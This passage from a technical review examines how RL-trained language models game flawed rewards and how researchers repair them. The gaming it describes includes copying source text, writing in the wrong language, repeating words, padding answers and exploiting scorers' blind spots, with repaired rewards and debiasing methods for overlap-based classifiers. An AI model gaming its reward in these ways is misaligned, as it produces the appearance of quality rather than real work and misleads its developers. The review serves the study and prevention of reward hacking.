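- **Support:** the checker accepts it with the passages as the source.

If the checker gives a probability p of support, a sentence that passes the first two tests earns

max(0, 1 − ln p / ln 0.5)

This is 0 when the probability is 0.5, 0.58 when it is 0.75, and 1 when it is 1. The training code then compares each sentence with all the other sentences in the group's answers. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence the advantage of its whole answer, so a copied sentence in a well-supported answer becomes more likely along with the rest. Under the new scheme, sentences without credit always get the lowest advantage in the group.

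On the five datasets, the Qwen model's copying fell from 28.1 to 22.2 per cent and its refusals from 4.9 to 0.2 per cent. It wrote 3.04 supported sentences of its own per answer, up from 2.17. Across four models, the repair cut the error rate of the sentences the models wrote themselves by a median of 38 per cent. Human annotators confirmed an improvement for the larger Llama model. They found 24.8 per cent of its sentences unsupported, down from 33.2 per cent before training.

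Pham and colleagues also removed the tests one at a time, which showed that neither could replace the other. Without the copying test, the Qwen model copied 33.3 per cent of its words. Without the content test, the share of empty sentences rose from 13.3 to 19.1 per cent, and the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, rose from 3.7 to 7.5 per cent.

The copying test matches exact words, so a close paraphrase counts as the policy's own sentence. The policies didn't exploit this weakness much. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, they wrote fewer near-copies than before training. However, they became too reluctant to refuse. When the passages didn't contain the answer, a language-model judge preferred the untrained model's refusals.

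### Repairs to translation rewards

In translation, the language of a word shows whether the policy has copied it. Apart from names and numbers, a source word seldom belongs in the translation. *Mending the Holes* uses this fact in its repaired reward:

- −25 if a program identifies the wrong language
- MetricX(x, y) + 20 · F1(x, y′) otherwise

Here x is the source, y is the translation, and y′ is the translation after a second program masks any segments in another language. F1 measures how well the words of the two texts match, based on their vectors. With w matched pairs, m source words and n target words, F1 equals 2w/(m + n).

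Masking lowers the score when the policy copies words from the source. Suppose the source and translation each have ten words, and the policy has copied two. The unmasked F1 is 20/20, or 1. Masking removes two pairs and two target words, which gives 16/18, or 0.89. With the weight of 20, copying the two words lowers the reward by 2.2 points.

The ablations used the same 8-billion-parameter model that had almost stopped writing in the requested language when trained with MetricX as the only reward. In the xCOMET results below, any translation in the wrong language gets the worst possible score.

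| Measure | Before training | MetricX and language check | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the wrong language | 7.67% | 3.96% | 4.44% |
| Average length in tokens (references: 62.0) | 83.0 | 79.1 | 65.2 |
| BLEU, from the seven selected languages | 15.7 | 12.4 | 18.1 |
| BLEU, into those languages | 18.8 | 13.7 | 20.9 |
| xCOMET, from those languages | 65.73 | 70.84 | 70.25 |
| xCOMET, into those languages | 69.46 | 72.95 | 72.43 |

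The language check corrected the output language, but BLEU fell below its level before training because the policy added too much content. Adding word matching to the reward brought the output close to the references in length and raised BLEU. *Mending the Holes* reports that the full reward gave the best results on both BLEU and xCOMET, but its figures show a slightly higher xCOMET score without word matching. MetricX and xCOMET are both learned metrics and miss some of the same errors, so BLEU is a more independent measure than xCOMET.

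A modest weight on word matching gave most of the benefit. With no word matching, BLEU averaged 12.9 on the validation set. It rose to 18.3 with a weight of 5 and 19.7 with a weight of 20, then fell to 16.7 with a weight of 25. The sudden drop shows that the weight needs tuning, although each setting seems to have been run only once.

People also preferred the repaired model to the untrained one. It won 42 per cent of comparisons and lost 24 per cent when translating Azerbaijani into Portuguese, and won 51 per cent and lost 10 per cent from English into Kannada. No experiment removed only the masking of foreign segments, so the results support the whole reward but don't isolate the effect of that step. The language check probably did more than masking to stop paraphrases of the source, because it works even when the policy has replaced every source word.

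In GRPO, such a large penalty shrinks the differences in advantage between the outputs that avoid it. Suppose that seven translations in the right language score 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. On their own, their advantages would run from −1.5 to 1.5. If an eighth translation is in the wrong language and scores −25, its advantage is −2.6 and the others run from 0.12 to 0.62. Even the worst of the seven becomes more likely, and the model learns little about which is best until wrong-language outputs are rare. Normalising each part of the reward separately before adding them up, as Wang and colleagues did for film dialogue, would preserve the differences in quality.

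Zhang and colleagues used a simpler language check for Tibetan and Chinese. It looks only at the script and gives 1 for a consistent output and 0 for a mixed one. With s as the cosine similarity to the reference and τ as the threshold, their reward is

R = 1.5 · max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)) + 1.0 · (script check)

They describe the check as a hard constraint, but because the reward is a sum, high similarity can make up for mixed scripts. If τ is near 0.56, the similarity their model had reached before reinforcement learning, a mixed output with a cosine above about 0.85 outscores a clean output below the threshold. Multiplying the two parts would prevent this. The check works because Tibetan and Chinese use different scripts. A script check couldn't catch a French sentence left in French when the user wanted German, since both languages use the Latin alphabet.

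The threshold can also remove some credit for echoes. In the running example, a threshold of 0.5 would reduce the echo's 0.40 to 0, while the good answer that is close to the reference would keep its 0.55. Frias found that the best threshold depends on how many words the texts share, so this is less reliable with trained encoders. Zhang and colleagues also tried a length constraint, but it didn't improve the translations and lowered the model's score on a Chinese reading test by about 2 points.

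A length constraint was more useful to Wieting and colleagues, whose policies had learned to write long sentences with repeated words. They first penalised only translations longer than the reference, but this favoured short ones. The final version penalises both:

R = [exp(1 − max/min)]^0.25 · cos(e(y), e(r))

where max and min are the lengths of the longer and the shorter text. A translation twice as long as the reference, or half as long, keeps about 78 per cent of its reward. One that is 10 per cent too long keeps 97.5 per cent. They chose the exponent of 0.25 because a weaker penalty worked slightly better in early experiments. They also continued to train the model to imitate reference translations, with a weight of 0.2 to 0.4, since the similarity score says little about fluency.

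Ordinary tests of the scorer would not have revealed the need for a length penalty. On two collections of human-rated translations, adding the penalty raised the correlation with human ratings only from 0.582 to 0.584 and from 0.531 to 0.532. Those translations came from systems that had not trained on this similarity score, so they were unlikely to contain the long repetitions that the reward encouraged.

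The penalty is also too weak to stop all repetition. In the earlier example of a five-word translation with two wrong words, writing each correct word twice raised the cosine from 0.60 to 0.72. The penalty for the three extra words lowers the reward only to 0.62, still slightly above the original 0.60. Replacing the two wrong words with repeats of correct ones raises the cosine to 0.75 without changing the length, so no penalty applies. This could be why repetition remained a problem in Turkish.

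## Training the scoring model to rely less on overlap

Masks and penalties leave the scorer's errors in place, so researchers have also tried to remove those errors by training the scorer differently. Many of these methods date from 2019 to 2021 and concern BERT classifiers. Most of the evidence comes from test sets such as HANS and PAWS, not from policies trained with the scorer as a reward.

### Counterexamples in the training data

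The simplest method is to add training examples in which the premise and hypothesis share most of their words but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, made such examples by swapping the subject and object of hypotheses from MNLI. They used the original sentence as the premise and the swapped one as the hypothesis, and labelled the pair "not entailed". For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI and trained BERT as usual.

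Adding 1,215 training pairs raised accuracy from 28 to 73 per cent on HANS pairs that fit the lexical overlap rule but aren't entailed, while MNLI accuracy stayed at 84 per cent. BERT also improved on constructions that the new pairs didn't contain, such as sentences with a prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors"), where accuracy rose from 41 to 89 per cent. Pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels brought no improvement. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT could already represent who did what to whom, and that a few examples were enough for it to start using this in entailment decisions.

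Passive sentences were an exception, with an accuracy of only 13 per cent even after the largest addition. BERT would therefore probably still accept the earlier example "The supplier paid her business partner", which reverses a passive premise. The extra pairs also made BERT less accurate when an overlapping hypothesis followed from the premise. Some of these pairs were also mislabelled, because "The buyer met the seller" does imply that the seller met the buyer.

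For an encoder, the counterexamples are hard negatives, which are wrong answers in the contrastive loss that share a text's words but not its meaning. In the earlier example with the gardening text, the loss was almost zero. Suppose the batch also contains the reference answer with "not" inserted. Its word-counting cosine is 0.91, higher than the good answer's 0.77, so with τ at 0.05 the loss rises to about 2.8. To lower it, the encoder has to treat "not" differently from other words.

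This kind of training has had mixed results. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) cites work in which BERT and similar models still struggled with negation after training on extra negated pairs. Training on scrambled sentences can also make a model too strict. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) added up to 2,500 PAWS pairs to a collection of question pairs from Quora. As the number grew, BERT correctly rejected more of the non-duplicates in PAWS but recognised fewer of the true duplicates, and its overall accuracy reached only 71.6 per cent.

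### Product of experts

Counterexamples require someone to write or generate them. In 2019 two groups independently published a method that uses the existing data. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, both trained the main classifier together with a second model that sees only the shortcut:

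1. Train a small model on overlap features alone, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise.
2. For each training pair, multiply its probability for each label by the main model's probability, and rescale the products so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust only the main model, so that the combined probabilities fit the correct labels.
4. Discard the overlap model and use the main model alone.

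Suppose there are two labels, and the overlap model gives "entailed" a probability of 0.9 while the main model gives it 0.5. The combined probability is

(0.9 · 0.5) / (0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.5) = 0.9

Training changes the main model's logit, the raw score that it converts into a probability. The size of the gradient is the difference between the combined probability and the correct answer (1 for "entailed", 0 for "not entailed"), so it is 0.1 if the label agrees with the overlap model and 0.9 if it doesn't. Without the overlap model, it would be 0.5 either way.

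If nine in ten high-overlap pairs are entailed, their nine pushes of 0.1 towards "entailed" cancel the tenth pair's push of 0.9 the other way. The main model then gains nothing by treating overlap as evidence, and has to find features that separate the tenth pair from the other nine. In ordinary training, nine pushes of 0.5 outweigh one of the same size, and a model that sees only overlap moves towards giving these pairs a 0.9 probability of entailment.

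Example reweighting strikes a similar balance by multiplying each pair's loss by 1 minus the overlap model's probability for the correct label. In the same example, the gradients become 0.05 and 0.45. The method needs pairs on which the overlap model is clearly wrong. When Clark and colleagues added an artificial cue that ruled out only one of the three labels, nearly all the weights were about the same. Reweighting reached 70.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.3 per cent for product of experts.

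Both methods learn less from the pairs that overlap predicts well, which effectively shrinks the training set. Deleting those pairs altogether is much worse, and in one such test by He and colleagues, MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5 to 51.7 per cent. Product of experts can also overcorrect. In another artificial test by Clark and colleagues, the main model could detect when the cue was unreliable, and in those cases it gave the label that the cue suggested a probability of only 22.5 per cent. A model that ignored the cue would have given that label 33 per cent. A variant called learned-mixin avoids this by having the main model set the shortcut model's weight for each example.

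### Confidence regularization

Utama and colleagues wanted the classifier to keep learning from every example. They first train an ordinary classifier, the teacher, and then train a second one to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, after flattening them wherever overlap alone gives the right answer. If the teacher gives label j the probability p_j, and the overlap model gives the correct label the probability β, the target for label j is

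p_j^(1−β) / Σₖ p_k^(1−β)

Suppose the teacher gives "entailment" a probability of 0.98 and the other two labels 0.01 each. When β is 0.1, the target for "entailment" is 0.97, almost the same as the teacher's probability. When β is 0.9, the target drops to 0.44, which is still the highest of the three.

The table gives accuracy before and after debiasing, in per cent, for BERT classifiers trained on MNLI.

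| Method | Reported by | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example reweighting | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 83.5 | 62.4 → 69.2 |
| Product of experts | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
| Learned-mixin | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 84.3 | 62.4 → 64.0 |
| Product of experts | Utama and colleagues | 84.6 → 83.0 | 61.1 → 69.2 |
| Confidence regularization | Utama and colleagues | 84.6 → 84.7 | 61.1 → 69.1 |

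The best of these classifiers still got about three in ten HANS pairs wrong, and some of the improvement may have little to do with overlap. When Utama and colleagues trained the second classifier on the teacher's unaltered probabilities, without any overlap model, HANS accuracy already rose to 64.4 per cent. He, Zha and Wang tried a shortcut model that saw only the hypothesis and so couldn't measure overlap. On the non-entailed pairs that test the lexical overlap rule, it raised BERT's F1 score from 7.8 to 79.8, compared with 70.9 for overlap features. The overlap features helped more on the subsequence and constituent rules, where scores reached 41.2 and 61.0, but with them MNLI accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

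For a reward, the probabilities matter as well as the labels. On MNLI, confidence regularization reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.0 to 5.4 percentage points. But by design it also lowers the probability of true statements that reuse the premise's words. If the reward is the logarithm of the entailment probability, as in the summarization work of Roit and colleagues, the drop in probability from 0.97 to 0.44 would lower the reward from −0.03 to −0.82. A policy might then avoid the source's words even where they are the most accurate.

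The same methods worked less well for detecting paraphrases, a task closer to what similarity rewards measure. Utama and colleagues trained BERT to recognise duplicate Quora questions and tested it on PAWS.

| Method | True duplicates accepted, Quora | True duplicates accepted, PAWS | False duplicates accepted, PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 71.0% | 50.1% |
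| Learned-mixin | 77.5% | 69.7% | 48.3% |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0% | 91.0% | 80.2% |

Product of experts cut the acceptance of false duplicates by 40 points, but much of this drop came from rejecting more pairs of every kind. The gap between acceptance rates for true and false duplicates grew only from 7 points to 21. Making the scorer stricter on all answers alike doesn't help under GRPO. The Quora data also left the model little to learn from, since overlap features alone gave the right answer for almost 80 per cent of the training pairs.

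### Finding shortcuts automatically

All these methods require developers to know the shortcut in advance. Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline, which identified the cues that BERT and RoBERTa rely on, also tries to remove that reliance. Each cue is a small program that checks whether a pair has a certain feature, so it can sort the training data without human annotation of that feature. Sorting by overlap and the three NLI labels gives six groups: high-overlap and low-overlap pairs with each label. The pipeline reduces the groups to equal size, so that overlap no longer predicts the label, and retrains only the classifier's last layer on them.

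Ravuru and Srivastava report that debiasing with the cues they found raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points. Product of experts, a 2019 method, remains competitive, as it raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4 to 63.8 per cent in their tests. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa helped more than either method, even without debiasing. Ravuru and Srivastava also found several shortcuts in RewardBench2, a collection of preference data for reward models, but they didn't train a policy with a corrected reward.

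Removing one shortcut can increase errors caused by another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains this with a simple linear model in which each feature adds a fixed amount to a hypothesis's score or subtracts it, and the classifier accepts hypotheses that score above zero. Suppose that the meaning of a true hypothesis adds 2, word overlap adds 1.5 and negation words subtract 3. A true hypothesis that reuses the premise's words but contains "never" scores 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, so the classifier correctly accepts it. After debiasing removes the effect of overlap, the score is 2 − 3 = −1, and the classifier wrongly rejects it.

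In the worst case, where overlap and negation both favour the wrong label, the total still rises from −2.5 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group, and that the model classifies every group correctly once the strength of meaning exceeds the combined strength of the remaining shortcuts. Real classifiers can show the same reversal, although they are not linear votes. On HANS, removing one shortcut lowered accuracy from 59.0 to 56.6 per cent, and removing six raised it to 62.3. Product of experts aimed at the known overlap bias reached 69.8.

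The model also shows why wrong labels in automatically edited data can matter. If p is how often meaning predicts the label, and R is the sum of the remaining shortcuts' log-odds, training can tolerate a share of wrongly labelled edits up to

(p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. With p at 0.95 and one remaining shortcut that is right 80 per cent of the time, the limit is about 17 per cent. With two such shortcuts it falls to 1 per cent.

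### Reweighting an encoder's dimensions

Cao tested eight general-purpose encoders on sentence pairs from STS-B, a benchmark on which people rated similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether each encoder placed the first sentence closer to its negation or to the second sentence. The encoders placed it closer to the second sentence in 77.25 per cent of cases when people had rated the pair as nearly equivalent, but the split was close to even when people had rated the pair as only roughly equivalent. In one example, a large BGE model gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a cosine similarity of 0.89 with a close paraphrase and 0.94 with its negation.

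Cao attributes this partly to how such benchmarks define similarity. Two sentences count as similar if they have the same topic and details, and the definition doesn't mention negation. An encoder can therefore contain information about negation that has little influence on the cosine similarity.

Cao's adapter tries to increase that influence without retraining the encoder. A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension of the embeddings. For each dimension k, Cao calculates how much larger its term is for a paraphrase than for a negation, averages this over the training examples, and divides by the largest average. The result, v_k, determines the dimension's weight:

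w_k = exp(a · v_k) / Σᵢ exp(a · vᵢ)

The adapter multiplies each embedding by these weights before taking the cosine. All dimensions count equally when a is 0, and when a is 2, the most useful dimension gets about seven times the weight of one that contributes nothing.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a paraphrase over a negation, STS-B | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| Negation combined with antonyms, weights learned on STS-B | 58.6% | 61.0% |
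| The same, weights learned on 200 examples of that task | 59.2% | 73.7% |
| Correlation with human similarity ratings, STS-B | 86.6 | 85.7 |

The figures are averages over the eight encoders, and guessing would score 33 per cent on the task with antonyms. The large gain from 200 examples supports Cao's view that the encoders already contain much of the information. The small gain from weights learned on another dataset suggests that each kind of negation needs its own weights. Cao recommends the adapter only for tasks that depend on negation, because fine-tuning or reweighting for negation can make an encoder worse at representing topic. The adapter probably wouldn't lower the score of a prompt echo, which usually stays on topic and contains no added negation.

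### Training on quality ratings

A developer can also train the scorer directly on judgments of quality. Li and colleagues did this with PrefBERT, a scorer built on ModernBERT, a recent encoder. It reads a reference answer and a policy's answer together and predicts a rating. The 19,000 training examples came from two collections of rated answers, one with mostly long answers and one that rates correctness in reading comprehension. They converted each rating s, from 1 to 5, into r = (s − 1)/4 and minimised the average of

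(predicted r − actual r)²

They then used GRPO with groups of four answers to train Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on open-ended questions and instructions. The comparison rewards were ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a general reward model with 3 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and four of the researchers rated the larger policy's answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them.

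| Reward | GPT-4's rating, smaller policy | GPT-4's rating, larger policy | Human rating, larger policy | Words per answer, larger policy | Answers with Markdown formatting, larger policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 | 29% |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 | 22% |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 | 24% |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 | 81% |
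| General reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 | 67% |

The study doesn't show that word overlap caused the smaller policy's large decline under BERTScore, from 3.21 to 2.47. Li and colleagues didn't measure how many words the answers shared with the prompts or references. They describe the answers of the larger policies trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore as generic and sometimes repetitive, and suggest that these rewards differed too little between answers to guide training. People saw no decline in the larger policy under BERTScore.

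The human ratings favour PrefBERT, but its printed average of 3.36 can't be right, because its averages on the three datasets are 3.5, 3.55 and 3.6. If those are correct, PrefBERT's advantage was larger than the table shows.

PrefBERT may still use overlap with the reference answer, since nobody has tested it on pairs that separate wording from quality. Training on ratings also introduces other shortcuts. The policy trained on the general reward model wrote answers more than three times as long as before, which scored well with GPT-4 but not with people. PrefBERT's policy used Markdown in most of its answers. The raters often found formatted answers more readable, so this may be a real improvement, but a policy could also learn to add headings and lists to answers with little content.

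### Using a debiased scorer as a reward

A policy trained on a debiased scorer can still find the errors that remain. After the subject–object swaps of Min and colleagues, BERT still accepted about 27 per cent of the false overlapping hypotheses. If its errors were independent, a group of eight such answers would contain at least one accepted answer with probability

1 − 0.73⁸ ≈ 0.92

The errors cluster in particular constructions, which makes them easier to exploit. BERT accepted 87 per cent of the false hypotheses built from passive sentences, so a policy that learned to use this one construction would earn the reward most of the time. Verbatim copies and vague statements would also keep their high scores.

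Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, examined what debiasing changes inside a classifier. They trained a simple probe to predict from BERT's internal vector whether every word in the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. In one debiased version, accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in the HANS test set rose from 38.9 to 75.3 per cent, but the probe's accuracy also rose, from 88.8 to 93.6 per cent. Across methods, overlap tended to be easier to detect from the internal vectors of classifiers that did better on HANS.

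Debiasing can change how a classifier uses overlap without removing the information. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a classifier has to detect overlap in order to rely on it less, but later fine-tuning might restore its earlier reliance on overlap. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports a method that makes several biases harder to extract while keeping ordinary accuracy.

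No published run seems to have trained a policy on an entailment classifier or encoder debiased against overlap. The closest work is on reward models trained on human preferences. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use the reward model to find its own errors. They steer a well-behaved policy towards word choices that score low, which produces good answers with low scores. They also steer a badly behaved policy towards word choices that score high, which produces bad answers with high scores. They then add the answers that the reward model ranks wrongly to its training data, with the correct ranking, and train it again.

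They did this for the 5 per cent of training examples they expected to have the most influence. The new reward model was on average more robust to lengthened answers, repeated harmful phrases and misspelled harmful words, and slightly less robust to capital letters. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on another.

Pathmanathan and Huang then trained policies with the old and new reward models. On the second dataset, the new one led to answers that a Gemini model rated slightly less harmful, with similar readability. This is direct evidence that correcting a reward model's errors doesn't have to harm the policy. They didn't test the overlap shortcut, so we can learn little about it from this result. They also stopped one of the two kinds of policy training early, which left less time for new errors in the reward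 model to show up. They don't claim that the reward model is robust in general, and they note that a search through texts can't find every failure.
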